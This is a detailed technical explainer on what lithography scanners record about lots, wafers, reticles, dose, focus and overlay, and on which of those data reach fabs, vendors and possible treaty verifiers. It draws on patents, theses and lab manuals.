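# What lithography scanners record, and which data reach the chip factory and the machine's maker

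## What happens to a wafer inside a scanner, and who uses the records?

A lithography scanner is a machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The pattern for one layer is on a plate called a reticle or mask. The scanner's optics project a reduced image of it, usually at a quarter of the size, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Each image covers only a small part of the wafer, called a field, so the machine prints one field after another. A field measures at most 26 by 33 mm on standard scanners and may hold one large chip or many small ones. The scanner lights only a narrow slit at any moment and moves the reticle and the wafer through it in opposite directions until the field is complete, whereas an older type of machine, the stepper, exposes the whole field at once. According to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*, a wafer takes almost 100 exposures and a machine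 can handle as many as 275 wafers an hour. At that rate, it makes roughly 27,000 exposures an hour.

One pass through a scanner prints one layer. Other machines then etch, coat or polish the wafer, and it returns with fresh resist to the same scanner or a different one for the next layer. A modern chip has a hundred or so layers, according to *TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021), a history of ASML's main machine platform on the company's website. A finished wafer therefore has records from many passes, usually on several machines, and a count of exposed wafers is much larger than a count of finished ones.

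Scanners differ mainly in their light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus it with lenses, and most use lasers with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres, both described in ASML's *Light and lasers*. The most capable DUV machines use immersion lithography, which keeps a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to allow finer features. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the beam must travel through a vacuum, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that mirrors replace the lenses. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners. *Photolithography Control System* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) names Nikon, Canon and the Chinese company SMEE as the other makers of lithography machines. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, chip factories (fabs) print the most intricate layers of an advanced chip with EUV and the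 rest with DUV. The records of a DUV machine can therefore concern an advanced chip too.

### One wafer's path through the machine

Fabs organise their work by the lot, a group of usually up to 25 wafers that go through the process together under one identifier. A lot travels between machines in a carrier, a closed box with a slot for each wafer. The carrier normally does not go to the scanner itself. *Apparatus Operable To Perform A Measurement Operation On A Substrate, Lithographic Apparatus* (Slotboom, Kramer and colleagues, 2018), an ASML patent application, describes the usual arrangement, in which the scanner stands next to a track, a set of machines that coats wafers with resist before exposure and develops them afterwards. A robot takes wafers in at the track's ports and delivers them to the scanner. One supervisory system controls both the track and the scanner.

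Work starts when a job arrives from the host, the fab computer that sends jobs to machines and receives their reports. The job identifies the lot and the recipe, the stored instructions for exposing one layer of one product. The recipe also describes the wafer and the patterns already on it. At this point the records are administrative and list the lot, recipe, reticle and time.

Handling robots then load the reticle and the first wafer. Loading generates events, which are short time-stamped entries showing that a wafer or reticle has reached a certain place. A scanner contains dozens of processors, and Zhang and Huang of the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics explain that all the processors share one clock for reporting data, events and alarms. The same time protocol synchronizes separate machines and even separate fabs, so anyone who holds the records of several machines can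 in principle arrange them in a single chronological order.

ASML's TWINSCAN scanners have two wafer tables. While one wafer is under the lens, sensors measure the next one on the other table, and then the tables swap. In 2021, Timings called TWINSCAN the only platform with two complete tables of this kind. A machine with a single table has to alternate between measuring and exposing.

The measuring begins with alignment, which determines where the wafer lies and how earlier processing has distorted it. A sensor reads the positions of small marks on the wafer, and the machine fits a model to them. A simple model has four to six parameters, for shift, rotation and scaling. Demanding layers need models with more than 15 or even 30 parameters, which require more marks. On the NXT:2050i, an immersion scanner, the sensor reads 55 marks per wafer at 295 wafers an hour, or about 16,000 mark positions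 an hour, as Raaijmakers (2021) reported from a talk by the ASML engineer Bart Paarhuis. Van Der Sanden, Van Haren and colleagues (2016) patented a way for the scanner to store these measurements and reuse them, either for a later layer on the same wafer or for other wafers that receive the same pattern (*Method of applying a pattern to a substrate, device manufacturing method*). The patent shows that ASML saw a use for keeping the data, but it doesn't prove that fabs work this way.

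Levelling follows alignment. It keeps the wafer's surface in focus, meaning in the plane where the projected image is sharpest. The surface height varies by hundreds of nanometres and sometimes by a micrometre or more, so a level sensor measures it across the wafer and software turns the readings into a map. Berghuis (2017), in *Categorical based feature modeling on a zero inflated performance measure*, a Delft master's thesis written with ASML, explains that the software divides the map into fields and calculates how the table should rise, sink and tilt during the scan of each field without exceeding its acceleration limits. The measuring side also checks for contamination. The exposure side then receives what Slotboom and colleagues describe as a complete set of recipe and measurement data, including the wafer's position, its grid of marks and its height map.

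The wafer slipping during the swap could ruin all these measurements, so the table holds it throughout. A small plate next to the wafer serves as a reference on both sides of the machine. On the measuring side, the sensor locates the wafer's marks relative to marks on this plate. Under the lens, seven sensors in the plate detect the image of marks on the reticle. This step, reticle alignment, adds a record of the reticle's position and shape to that of the wafer. The machine can then calculate where the reticle's image will land on the wafer, because both have been located relative to the same plate.

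During exposure, the wafer moves in a zigzag under the lens, so the machine scans some fields upwards and others downwards. Each field must receive the right dose, which is the light energy delivered per unit area, measured in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). The dose affects the width of the printed lines and the number of wafers the machine can process per hour. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260* gives that machine's speed as 270 wafers an hour at a dose of 340 mJ/cm². To control the dose, the machine measures the energy of individual laser pulses and adjusts the light while both stages are moving. Exposure produces readings of dose, focus and stage position for every field, but the machine does not necessarily keep them all.

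The scanner then records another event as the wafer leaves for the track. Zhang and Huang report that exposing a wafer typically takes dozens of seconds, and exposing a lot takes several minutes. The fab measures overlay later, usually with a separate instrument. Overlay is the error in position between the newly printed layer and the layer beneath it. It is easy to confuse with alignment, which the scanner measures before it prints. ASML aims for an overlay of about one nanometre on its best machines.

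The scanner can also record an error when a measurement falls outside its threshold. According to Berghuis, the machine may then repeat some measurements, reject the wafer or the whole lot, or go down until someone repairs it.

The order of these steps is about as well documented as anything in this field. Slotboom and colleagues present it as known practice, and the talk that Raaijmakers reported matches their description in detail. Those two accounts are not independent, since Paarhuis's name is on the patent application, but Zhang and Huang, who are outside the company, give the same sequence. Public sources contain much less information about which of the resulting data the machine stores, and for how long.

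### Who uses the records

The host connects to the manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks every lot in the fab and determines where it goes next. *From Hype to Impact* (2025), a white paper from the industry association SEMI, calls this system the fab's "central orchestrator". The scanner has to report only a few things to the host and the execution system, but promptly: whether the lot has finished, whether the machine rejected any wafers, whether the right reticle is in place, and whether the machine can take more work. It sends these reports to the host over SECS/GEM, SEMI's standards for controlling machines and collecting their messages.

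Process control also needs measurements made outside the scanner. After a lot leaves the scanner, an inspection tool measures overlay and line width on its wafers, and software uses the errors to correct the settings for the next lot. This is called run-to-run control. ASML sells these measuring tools as well as scanners, and promotes combining their results with sensor data from inside the scanner. Slotboom and colleagues give an example of why this helps. Suppose a fab has several etching machines and one distorts wafers in its own way. The fab would want the scanner to use a different alignment model for wafers from that etcher. To choose the model, the software needs the scanner's alignment data, the overlay measurements and the history of each wafer, all matched to one another.

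The same comparison can reveal a false correction, which neither set of data can do alone. If the distortion the scanner measured also appears in the overlay data, the wafer really has changed shape and the scanner should correct for it. If it does not, processing has probably damaged the alignment marks, and a complicated model would only add error.

Fault detection, by contrast, is used to catch a machine or wafer that departs from normal before the problem affects more wafers. It needs many sensor readings with little delay. Silicon Semiconductor's *Why the global semiconductor industry needs SEMI EDA standards* lists it together with run-to-run control and virtual metrology, which predicts process results from sensor data.

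The fab's engineers use the records to answer less predictable questions, such as why yield fell on one product or why one scanner runs slower than its neighbour. Paarhuis told his audience that it is quite easy to raise a scanner's throughput by shortening the sensor measurements, but that overlay and focus then suffer, so engineers have to judge a machine on both speed and accuracy. They also use equipment data to plan maintenance before a part fails. Some of the data they need is deep in log files, and equipment makers and analytics firms can provide access to it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *IC Equipment Communication Standards Struggle As Data Volumes Grow*.

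The last user of the records is the vendor, the company that built the scanner and usually services it. Software recovers from some faults, and field engineers deal with others. The engineers want the error log and the condition of the parts, because the fab loses output until the scanner is repaired. Berghuis's thesis shows how the vendor can use such data on a larger scale. It drew on an ASML database of logged errors from three types of immersion scanner at customers' sites over the year to 30 October 2016. Berghuis examined which of 36 kinds of levelling error caused the most unscheduled downtime. Of the four worst, Berghuis recommended shortening the stoppages for two and reducing how often the other two occurred. Further analysis of one error pointed to the machine's location and details of its configuration, and no single customer could have made that comparison across the whole group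 of machines.

The names of the errors in the thesis are confidential, so the worst four appear only as A, B, C and D. Berghuis left out the data on rejected wafers and lots because they were too inconsistent. ASML could evidently analyse downtime at its customers' sites, but the thesis is weaker evidence that it had a reliable count of the wafers those customers produced.

The vendor's designers also use measurements, to improve the product. They noticed a pattern in overlay data that flipped between fields scanned upwards and fields scanned downwards. They traced it to the pellicle, a thin film that protects the reticle from dust and bends as the reticle accelerates. This bending shifted the image by 0.5 to 1 nanometre, and a model on the scanner now predicts the correction to within 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres.

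Researchers who study how states could verify an AI agreement are interested in chipmaking machines because these machines limit how many advanced chips a fab can make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could count a fab's lithography machines to bound its output, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes instruments on chipmaking machines that would reveal whether a fab was under-reporting its production. Governments also want to know whether a scanner is running somewhere that export controls forbid. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary told ASML that an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML denied ever having shipped one there, and Washington published no evidence.

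## What does a scanner record about lots, wafers and reticles?

A scanner's production record consists mostly of names, times and counts. Its exposure job record specifies which wafers in a lot to expose, with which recipe, layer and reticle, and at what settings. The lot report records the outcome, such as when the lot started and ended, how many wafers the machine processed and what went wrong. ASML and Canon often call a recipe a job, while Nikon has also called it a process program.

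One of the most complete public lists of the items in a lot report appears in a Nikon patent, *Lithography information control system* (Umatate and Yamaguchi, 1993), which describes a system that gathers data from a line of steppers. For each lot, the system stores the start and end times, the end status (normal or error), the names of the lot, product and process step, the number of wafers processed, and error statistics. It logs each reticle change separately, with its times and status. It also keeps daily totals for each machine of lots, wafers, reticle changes, failed particle checks on reticles, and errors in the stepper and in the track.

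A much later Canon patent application, *Information processing apparatus and information processing method* (Takiguchi and Kita, 2021), covers scanners as well as steppers and also uses the lot as its basic unit. It describes a management computer that shows results for each lot and lets the user open a lot to see each wafer. The computer can calculate a lot's figure from those of its wafers, for example as a mean or a maximum, and a mean can hide one unusual wafer.

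Neither patent proves what a particular machine in a fab stores today, and operating manuals are hard to obtain. The University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) restricts access to the procedures for its ASML stepper at the vendor's request, according to UCSB Nanofab's *Stepper 3 (ASML DUV)*. But university cleanrooms have published some instructions for the PAS 5500, an ASML family older than TWINSCAN. They show which entries the machine reads from an object and which a person types in.

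### Lots and wafers

At the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), the user of a PAS 5500/200 stepper enters the lot's details at the machine. RIT's *ASML Stepper* (2022) lists these as a batch ID, a job name, a layer ID, the number of wafers or cassettes to expose, and a batch type, which marks the batch as production or one of several kinds of test. The batch ID is the name the user gives the wafers, and the manual mentions no check of that name against anything on the wafers.

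In an automated fab, the host computer supplies the lot name. Mouri's *Exposure apparatus, semiconductor manufacturing apparatus, and semiconductor manufacturing method*, a Canon patent granted in 2002, describes a host that picks the job for each lot from a database and sends it to a stepper. The fab decides what the name means. If its database links a lot to a certain memory chip, the scanner receives a lot name and perhaps a product name, and neither contains anything the scanner could check.

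An individual wafer can carry its own mark. In *Individual wafer history storage for overlay corrections*, an ASML patent filed in 2006, a module at the scanner reads a sign on the wafer, such as a barcode. The patent also allows a cheaper method, in which the system reads the lot's code and counts the wafers as they arrive, so that a wafer is identified as, for example, the third wafer of lot B0012. This works as long as nobody changes the order. If someone removes the second wafer before loading, every later wafer is matched with the history of the wafer before it. *Lithography Apparatus, And Method Of Manufacturing Article*, a 2015 Canon application for a machine that writes patterns with charged particles, also lists a lot number and a number for the loading order.

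Nikon lists a third arrangement, called Linked Litho, among its scanner options. When the track hands a wafer to the scanner, it also sends the wafer's identifier, and both machines then use that identifier. The scanner's record therefore includes an identifier for each wafer, although the scanner itself has not read it.

The carrier's identifier and the slot number also tend to come from elsewhere, since the carrier normally stops at the track. In Umatate and Yamaguchi's system, the first wafer of a lot returns to the first slot and the second to the second slot, so slot and wafer numbers agree unless something disturbs the sequence. Wafers don't always go through the track, however. *Applied Design Research of the Operator-Machine Interaction* (Bootsma, 2024), a Delft master's thesis on ASML's EUV machines, describes operators opening a door on the system and placing a box of wafers inside.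 Nikon sells a carrier opener that attaches to the scanner, but only for maintenance, and tells customers to load their own wafers through the track. A scanner can therefore expose wafers that never appear in the track's records, and any comparison of scanner and track records would have to allow for them.

The names in a raw log may not match any of these identifiers. *Data transmission method, non-transitory storage medium, data transmission device, lithography apparatus* (2017), a Canon patent application, describes a stored table that links the identifiers a machine shares with an external device to the machine's own identifiers. An outsider who has the log but not the table might see that something happened to an object without knowing which lot it belonged to.

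### Recipes and layers

A recipe's name does not necessarily identify the layer. On RIT's stepper, one recipe, called a job, can hold up to 30 layers, usually all the layers a design needs, and the user picks the layer when starting the batch. A single layer may also have several layer IDs. RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020) lists what a job contains: the grid of fields on the wafer, the alignment marks, the images on each reticle and their places on the wafer, and the dose, focus and illumination for each image on each layer.

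The names are free text. RIT asks users to put their own name, project number or class in the job name. UCSB Nanofab's *ASML Job Set-up procedure for Standard Jobs* says the easiest way to make a new job is to open an old one and rename it. A production fab surely sets stricter naming rules of its own.

The recipe name doesn't determine the settings either. RIT's users can adjust energy, focus and tilt on the batch screen after choosing the job. In the Nikon system, a controller adds corrections to the program based on measurements from the first wafer. So two lots with the same recipe name may have received different exposures, and only a record of the values would show the difference. Takiguchi and Kita separate the recipe, which several machines share, from parameters that belong to one machine. Their display can highlight the conditions that differ between two lots, so the computer must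 store each lot's conditions as well as the recipe name.

For many of its scanners, Nikon offers an option that checks whether a sub-recipe (a supplementary file of exposure conditions) is the right version and prevents its use on a machine it was not meant for. The scanner must therefore have the version information during the check, but it is unclear whether it copies the version into the lot report.

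### Reticles

The reticle is the object a lithography machine can best identify on its own. RIT's stepper reads a barcode on the reticle while removing it from its carrier, and the job specifies the expected code. The reticle entry is stronger evidence than the lot name because it is based on an object that was physically in the machine.

At UCSB, the customer chooses the barcode's text and the mask maker, Toppan, prints it on the reticle. The code isn't derived from the circuit pattern, so a customer could order two different patterns with the same code. Some reticles have no barcode, and RIT's users must type the identifier each time they load one of these. The manual does not indicate whether the machine's record distinguishes a typed identifier from a scanned one.

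Other machines identify the reticle from its box. Mouri's Canon stepper has a barcode reader for the reticle cassette, and Nikon offers a reader for electronic tags on reticle pods, the sealed boxes that protect reticles in transport. The box identifies the reticle correctly only if the right reticle is inside, so Nikon's software for automatic reticle transport checks the reticle's ID after the pod arrives and before the scanner can use the reticle. Nikon also sells several kinds of barcode reader to suit its customers' different reticles. On ASML's EUV machines, according to Bootsma, people check the reticle inventory at the machine's console.

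Even a correct reticle identifier may not show which pattern the machine printed, because one reticle can hold the patterns for several layers. Both university guides explain how to make such a reticle. Blades in the stepper cover the parts that the user doesn't want, and an offset moves the chosen part into place. The record of the pattern then consists of the reticle identifier and the image's name, size and offset.

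A wafer can still be patterned with the wrong reticle despite the barcodes. *ASML CD Cals*, a log of test wafers that UCSB staff kept by hand in 2023 and 2024, includes one such case in an entry for 29 October 2024, but gives no cause. A barcode check compares the reticle with the one listed in the job, so it can't detect that the job lists the wrong one.

### Times, rejected wafers and aborted lots

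Machines save time by letting lots overlap, so a lot's start and end times can be ambiguous. Mouri's stepper loads the next job and the next reticle while the last wafer of the previous lot is still on its way out. It can notify the host both when that wafer starts to leave and when it has left, which gives the same lot two plausible end times. Nikon's Job Cascade option also begins preparing the next lot before the current one has finished. Adding up the durations of all the lots in a day could therefore give more hours than the machine worked.

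When a Nikon scanner returns a rejected wafer to the track, an optional signal distinguishes it from properly exposed wafers. Nikon's software also supports a separate reject carrier for "abnormally processed" wafers. That phrase could include wafers that were partly exposed before something failed, so the wafers in a count of rejects may not all be unexposed. Berghuis left rejections out of the study of ASML's error database.

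An aborted lot is harder to interpret. Umatate and Yamaguchi's report gives only "normal" or "error" as the end status, and a lot that ended in error may have had all, some or none of its wafers exposed. The number of processed wafers and the times of events would help show how far the lot got. Counting job starts can also mislead. According to the UCSB log for 4 September 2024, alignment trouble forced staff to run the program several times before the machine exposed the wafer, so a count of job starts would have overstated the work done that day.

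### Four counts from one lot

Four different numbers can all pass for "the number of wafers" or "the amount of exposure" in a lot:

- Wafers loaded are the physical wafers that enter the system for the job.
- Wafers exposed are the different wafers on which the scanner has exposed at least one field. Each wafer counts once, however often it returns.
- Exposure passes are visits to the exposure position during which the scanner exposes the wafer. A wafer that comes back for a second exposure adds a second pass.
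- Fields exposed are the individual field exposures, added up over all passes.

A hypothetical lot has 25 wafers. The scanner rejects 2 of them before exposure and exposes the other 23. An inspection then finds a fault in the pattern on one wafer. The fab strips the resist from that wafer, coats it again and sends it back to the scanner as a separate job, which is called rework. The scanner has now made 24 passes on 23 wafers. At 96 fields per wafer, it has exposed 24 × 96 = 2,304 fields.

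| Count | Number | Record that would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers loaded | 25 | The wafer list of the first job, or the track's record of wafers taken from the carrier |
| Wafers exposed | 23 | Exposure entries for individual wafers, counting each wafer identifier once |
| Exposure passes | 24 | The same entries, counting all of them, or the exposed-wafer totals of the two lot reports (23 + 1) |
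| Fields exposed | 2,304 | The exposure log, if it has an entry for every field, or the number of passes multiplied by the fields in the recipe |

The 2 rejected wafers would appear in the reject signals or in the difference between the job's wafer list and the exposure entries. If the fab fixes the problem and sends them through the scanner the next day, the lot will have 25 wafers exposed and 26 passes, so the counts depend on when someone checks.

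Only 23 wafers have the pattern here, but adding up the lot reports and treating the total as a number of wafers would give 24. Wafer identifiers prevent this error if the reworked wafer keeps the same identifier when it returns. If the fab creates a new lot name for rework and the scanner identifies wafers by lot and loading order, the reworked wafer will look like a new one. Only the fab's history of the wafer could then connect the two records.

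Umatate and Yamaguchi don't say whether the "number of processed wafers" in their Nikon patent counts a wafer once or twice if it goes through twice. ASML (2010) used similar wording when it announced that two scanners, an XT:870 and an XT:400 at different customers' sites in Asia, had each processed more than 4,000 wafers within 24 hours. It also described a "million wafer club" for scanners that process over a million wafers in 365 days. These figures measure productivity and almost certainly count passes, so a wafer that went through the same scanner for ten layers would add ten to the total.

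The number of exposure fields on a wafer varies with the product, so the count for a lot has to come from that lot's recipe. Nikon quotes the speed of its S625E immersion scanner, at least 280 wafers an hour, for 300 mm wafers with 96 fields. At the full size of 26 by 33 mm, 96 fields would cover about 82,400 square millimetres, but the wafer's area is only about 70,700, so some full-size fields must extend past the edge, where part of the exposure is wasted. RIT's users can expose the whole wafer or only its inner part, and can delete single fields or entire rows.

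Multiplying by that figure also assumes that every pass was complete. If the rework in the invented lot had stopped after 40 fields, the true total would be 2,248 fields, although the scanner would still have made 24 passes. An option that Nikon lists for several of its older models is evidence that some scanners log individual fields. For each lot, the software picks out the fields in which dose, focus or the synchronization of the two stages exceeded a limit, and gives the reason. The software needs data on single fields to do this, but the scanner may not keep an entry for every good field after the analysis.

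### Rework, multiple patterning and test wafers

Rework can involve many wafers. In Umatate and Yamaguchi's basic scheme, the first wafer of a lot serves as a pilot. The stepper exposes it and an instrument measures the result. If the result is poor, the track strips the wafer and the stepper tries again with corrected settings, up to a fixed number of attempts. A faster version continues with the rest of the lot while the pilot is being measured. If the pilot fails, the system strips and recoats every wafer exposed so far. If a failure stopped a 25-wafer lot after the tenth wafer and the second attempt succeeded, the stepper would make 35 passes on 25 wafers.

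How rework appears in the records depends on where it takes place. *Lithographic processing cell, lithographic apparatus, track and device manufacturing method* (Kruijswijk, De Leeuw and colleagues, 2008), an ASML patent, describes a rework station and measuring instruments inside the lithography cell, which consists of the scanner and the track. A faulty wafer can then go straight back for another exposure without a change of reticle. The second pass might produce no new job or reticle entry, in which case only the wafer-level records would show it.

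Multiple patterning also raises the counts, because the fab splits a layer that is too dense to print at once into two or more patterns and prints them in turn. If the wafer leaves the scanner for etching between exposures, the scanner records separate, ordinary passes with different reticles, and the counts alone don't show that these passes belong to one layer of the chip. The layer names may show it if the fab has chosen names that make it clear.

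The two exposures can also take place in a single visit. Nikon's Quick Reticle Change option swaps two reticles while the wafer stays on its table. Each wafer then makes one pass but receives two exposures per field, so the invented lot would still show 24 passes but 4,608 field exposures. Similarly, the sample job in the UCSB guide places two images in each cell of a three-by-three grid, which gives 18 exposures in 9 places.

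Some passes produce no circuit layer. On the PAS 5500, layer zero usually contains only the alignment marks that later layers need, so the wafer receives just a few small exposures. In a count of passes, this counts the same as a pass that covers the wafer in chip patterns.

Test wafers also add passes. The UCSB log has 58 entries between 10 February 2023 and 1 November 2024, including nine in August 2024, and many entries list two wafers. The staff were checking that the stepper and the resist process still printed circles of the right size. UCSB's cleanroom is a research facility, so the log can't be used to estimate the share of test wafers in a commercial fab.

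On RIT's stepper, the batch type records the mode that a user selected, which may differ from the wafer's purpose. Some batch types are for tests that vary the focus, the energy or both across a wafer. But RIT also tells users to select one of these types, with the variation set to zero, when they want to expose a blank wafer without alignment. The machine then prints the normal pattern at constant settings under a test label, so filtering by batch type may not reliably separate the tests from production.

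Users can expose a wafer without a job. For example, the test that finds the lowest dose needed to clear the resist runs from a separate menu, where specifying a reticle is optional. It exposes one wafer and produces a report of the exposure pattern. A search of the job records might miss that wafer, but a count based on wafer table movements or light source pulses should include it.

### How long the machine keeps the records

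No public manual or patent appears to state how long a scanner keeps its lot reports. Umatate and Yamaguchi's system saves them to a hard disk or optical disc and analyses them day by day, but this storage belongs to a separate computer that serves the whole line. The inventors gave three reasons for not leaving this work to the host computer, none of which concerns how long the stepper's own computer could keep its records. The host's communication link lacked the capacity for so much data, its software was hard to adapt to the details of lithography machines, and the extra load would have limited its other functions.

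Some data survive for years. HGP's *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary*, a document for the sale of a used scanner, lists test results dated from January 2005 to September 2012, though its entry for throughput is "no recent data". The results measure the machine's performance and don't include lots or products. The summary doesn't state whether the seller took them from the scanner or from a service file.

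## What does a scanner record about dose, focus and overlay?

Lot reports identify and count the wafers. To find out how well the scanner printed them, an engineer compares the recipe settings with the machine's sensor readings. Many of these readings are indirect, so a logged value may be a calculation or a prediction.

| | Setting | What the scanner measures | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Light energy per unit area | Energy of the light pulses, before they reach the reticle | Every pulse |
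| Focus | Focus and tilt offsets | Height of the wafer's surface, then height and tilt of the table | One height map per wafer, then throughout each scan |
| Overlay | Corrections for shift, size and rotation | Positions of alignment marks, but normally not the overlay itself | Every wafer, before exposure |

### Dose

The dose at a point on the wafer depends on how strong the light is and how long the point stays in it. Suppose that a power P falls evenly on a slit of length L and width W. The power per unit area is P/(LW). The wafer crosses the width of the slit at speed v, so each point is in the light for a time W/v. *Lithographic apparatus and method* (2018), an ASML patent, defines the dose as the power per unit area added up over that time. For steady light this is a simple product:

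D = P/(LW) × W/v = P/(Lv)

The slit's width doesn't affect the dose, because a wider slit spreads the same light more thinly but exposes each point on the wafer for longer. If 2.34 watts reach the wafer through a slit 2.6 cm long, and the wafer moves at 30 cm per second, the dose is 2.34/(2.6 × 30) = 0.03 joules per square centimetre, or 30 mJ/cm².

At that speed, a field 33 mm long takes about 110 milliseconds. *GPU Acceleration of Real-Time Control Loops* (2019) gives the same figure for a slow field scan in an EUV machine, and about 70 milliseconds for a fast one. With the power unchanged, the fast scan would deliver about 19 mJ/cm². The scan time therefore gives a rough estimate of a field's dose, but only if the power is also known.

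Real scanners use pulsed light, so the controller also has to set how many pulses each point receives. In *Lithographic scanning exposure projection apparatus*, an expired ASML patent, Straaijer and De Jager explain why this should be close to a whole number. If the wafer moves by a twentieth of the slit's width between pulses, each point receives 20 of them. If the speed or timing is slightly off, some points receive 19 or 21, which leaves bands of uneven exposure on the wafer. Their controller first calculates how many full-strength pulses the dose requires. The laser fires at full strength if the result is close enough to a whole number. Otherwise, the controller rounds the number up, weakens the pulses and adjusts the speed. A dose that needed 20.4 full pulses would become 21 pulses at about 97% of full energy. The dose therefore can't be worked out from the pulse energy alone or the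 scan speed alone.

In the 2018 patent, a partly transparent mirror diverts a few per cent of the beam, or less, to a sensor such as a photodiode. The mirror can be in the illuminator, the optics that shape the light before it reaches the reticle. The sensor measures the power of each pulse, at about 6,000 pulses a second in the patent's example. A controller uses the readings to adjust the laser's voltage. The relation between voltage and power drifts, so the machine has to recalibrate it from time to time.

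This sensor cannot measure the light that reaches the wafer, because it samples the light before the reticle and the projection lens. The machine therefore runs a separate calibration with no reticle in place, in which the wafer table carries a second sensor through the beam. In one version, the second sensor receives about 240 pulses. Comparing the two sensors' readings shows how the light is distributed across the slit. In the patent, this calibration can run before every wafer or once every several wafers.

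The logged dose is therefore probably calculated from the upstream reading and the latest calibration. If the lens transmitted less light after that calibration, the wafer would receive less than the logged dose. The logged dose also applies to a clear part of the reticle, because the patent's calculation leaves out the pattern. A reticle that blocks half the light halves the energy that enters the resist, but the recorded dose stays the same.

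EUV sources fire much faster. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma*, by ASML's van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues (2021), describes a source that produces 50,000 pulses a second by firing a laser at droplets of tin. A field takes about 5,000 pulses in about 100 milliseconds, and the source then stops for several milliseconds while the wafer moves to the next field. The beam is about 1 cm wide at the reticle, which makes it about 2.5 mm wide on the wafer. A point on the wafer crosses the beam in 7 or 8 milliseconds and receives 350 to 400 pulses, so one faulty pulse matters far less than it would among 20.

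A reading for every pulse would come to half a million values for a wafer with 100 fields, or 12.5 million for a lot of 25 wafers. Public documents don't show whether any scanner keeps them all. A few values per field, such as the average dose and the largest error, would take up far less space and would be enough for the Nikon software that picks out fields with excessive dose errors.

### The light source's own records

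The laser that supplies a DUV scanner is usually a separate machine with its own sensors, so it can provide a second record of the same light. Cymer, a laser maker that ASML later bought, introduced SmartPulse and described it as the first program to monitor the light source wafer by wafer (Cymer, 2011). Cymer (2012) reported that several chipmakers had installed it and could upload its data to their fab-wide fault detection systems.

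Cacouris and Seong write in the trade magazine *Laser Focus World* that Cymer's lasers measure wavelength and bandwidth as well as energy, and that newer sensors add images of the beam. Bandwidth is the spread of wavelengths in the light. A lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different distance, so a wider spread blurs the image and can change the width of the printed lines, even when the dose is correct.

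*Technology for monitoring shot-level light source performance data* (Matsunaga, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2014) describes a system from Gigaphoton, a Japanese laser maker. The system records energy, wavelength and bandwidth for each shot, which here means the exposure of one field. An extra module measures the beam's shape, direction, divergence and polarization. Gigaphoton could add the system to its existing argon fluoride lasers, which produce the 193-nanometre light.

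The system identifies the start and end of each wafer and shot from the bursts of firing signals that the scanner sends to the laser. It stores the readings in sequence and sorts them by wafer or shot. Another Gigaphoton program then converts them to the customer's format and passes them to the fab's fault-detection system. Users can also view or download the stored data directly.

A burst of firing signals doesn't identify the lot or the product, so someone has to match its time with the scanner's or the fab's records to find the lot. The laser's data do provide a count of exposures that doesn't depend on job records, but that count would need some cleaning because the laser also fires during calibrations, when there is no wafer under the lens.

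### Focus

The recipe can set offsets for focus and tilt, which the scanner combines with the height map it makes of each wafer before exposure. The level sensor's beams interact with the layers and patterns already on the wafer, which makes the measured height wrong in places. Berghuis lists correcting this error among the software's tasks, along with controlling drift and tilt between the level sensor and the system that measures the table's position, since the two must agree on what counts as zero. A stored map might contain raw or corrected heights, and anyone who compares wafers with different layers needs to know which.

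Contamination on the wafer or the table can spoil both focus and overlay. A particle stuck to the table should produce a bump in the same place on successive wafers, while a particle on the back of a wafer should affect only that wafer. Old height maps are therefore useful for comparison, even when every wafer passed at the time. Engineers have also used them to detect gross defects and trace them to the machine that caused them.

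During exposure, the table can't follow every bump, because its acceleration is limited and the whole slit has to be in focus at once. So the planned path already leaves some error, and the table's actual movement adds more.

In an invented example, a point on the surface is 40 nanometres too high. Ideally, the table would be 40 nanometres lower when the point passes through the slit. The plan lowers it by only 34, as a compromise with the neighbouring areas, and the table actually drops by only 31. The point is therefore 9 nanometres out of focus, with 6 due to the plan and 3 due to the table's movement. The machine can calculate the 6 nanometres from the height map before it exposes the field. The other 3 appear only during the scan, in the readings from the sensors that track the table.

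Each point spends several milliseconds in the slit, so its focus error is an average over that time, and any vibration around the average blurs the image further. Even if the scanner records small values for both, the image may not be sharp, because the lens's plane of focus could have shifted or the level sensor could have misjudged the surface.

Berghuis writes that the machine logs all kinds of measurements while it processes a wafer. Some of the data can leave the scanner. *Spatial Virtual Metrology Prediction Using Multimodal Machine Data* (2026), a US patent application, describes a prediction program that collects levelling data in a central data store. The program can also use servo data from the control system that keeps the reticle and the wafer aligned. The application doesn't show how much detail a particular scanner model exports.

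The printed pattern is a more direct test of focus. Engineers print a focus-exposure map, a set of fields in which focus and dose vary step by step, and examine it under an electron microscope. The process window is the set of focus and dose combinations that give an acceptable pattern. *LithoWorld* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to calculate, from a microscope image, the correction that would bring the pattern back into the window. The study used 173 groups of images and tested the model on 200 pairs from 73 of them. The corrections reached the window in 88.5% of cases, 2.5 percentage points more than the best competing method, but reached the window's interior in only 46%, a lead of 6 points.

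LithoWorld uses microscope images, not scanner data. Images show the actual result, but only for the patterns someone examines under a microscope, whereas the scanner produces a height map for every wafer. Far fewer published studies predict focus from scanner data than predict overlay.

### Overlay

The scanner measures alignment marks before exposure so it can place the new layer on the existing pattern. An instrument can measure overlay only after the track has developed the resist, by comparing marks in the two layers.

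A separate instrument normally measures overlay because scanner time is scarce. MathWorks' *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning* gives a general rule for TWINSCAN machines that measuring a wafer's alignment marks must not take longer than exposing the wafer before it. Measuring the large number of marks needed for a proper overlay model would take too long. An overlay measurement takes about one minute, according to the 2026 patent application. A scanner that exposes 295 wafers an hour finishes one every 12 seconds, so a fab would need about five instruments to check every wafer from one scanner. Fabs usually measure a sample instead.

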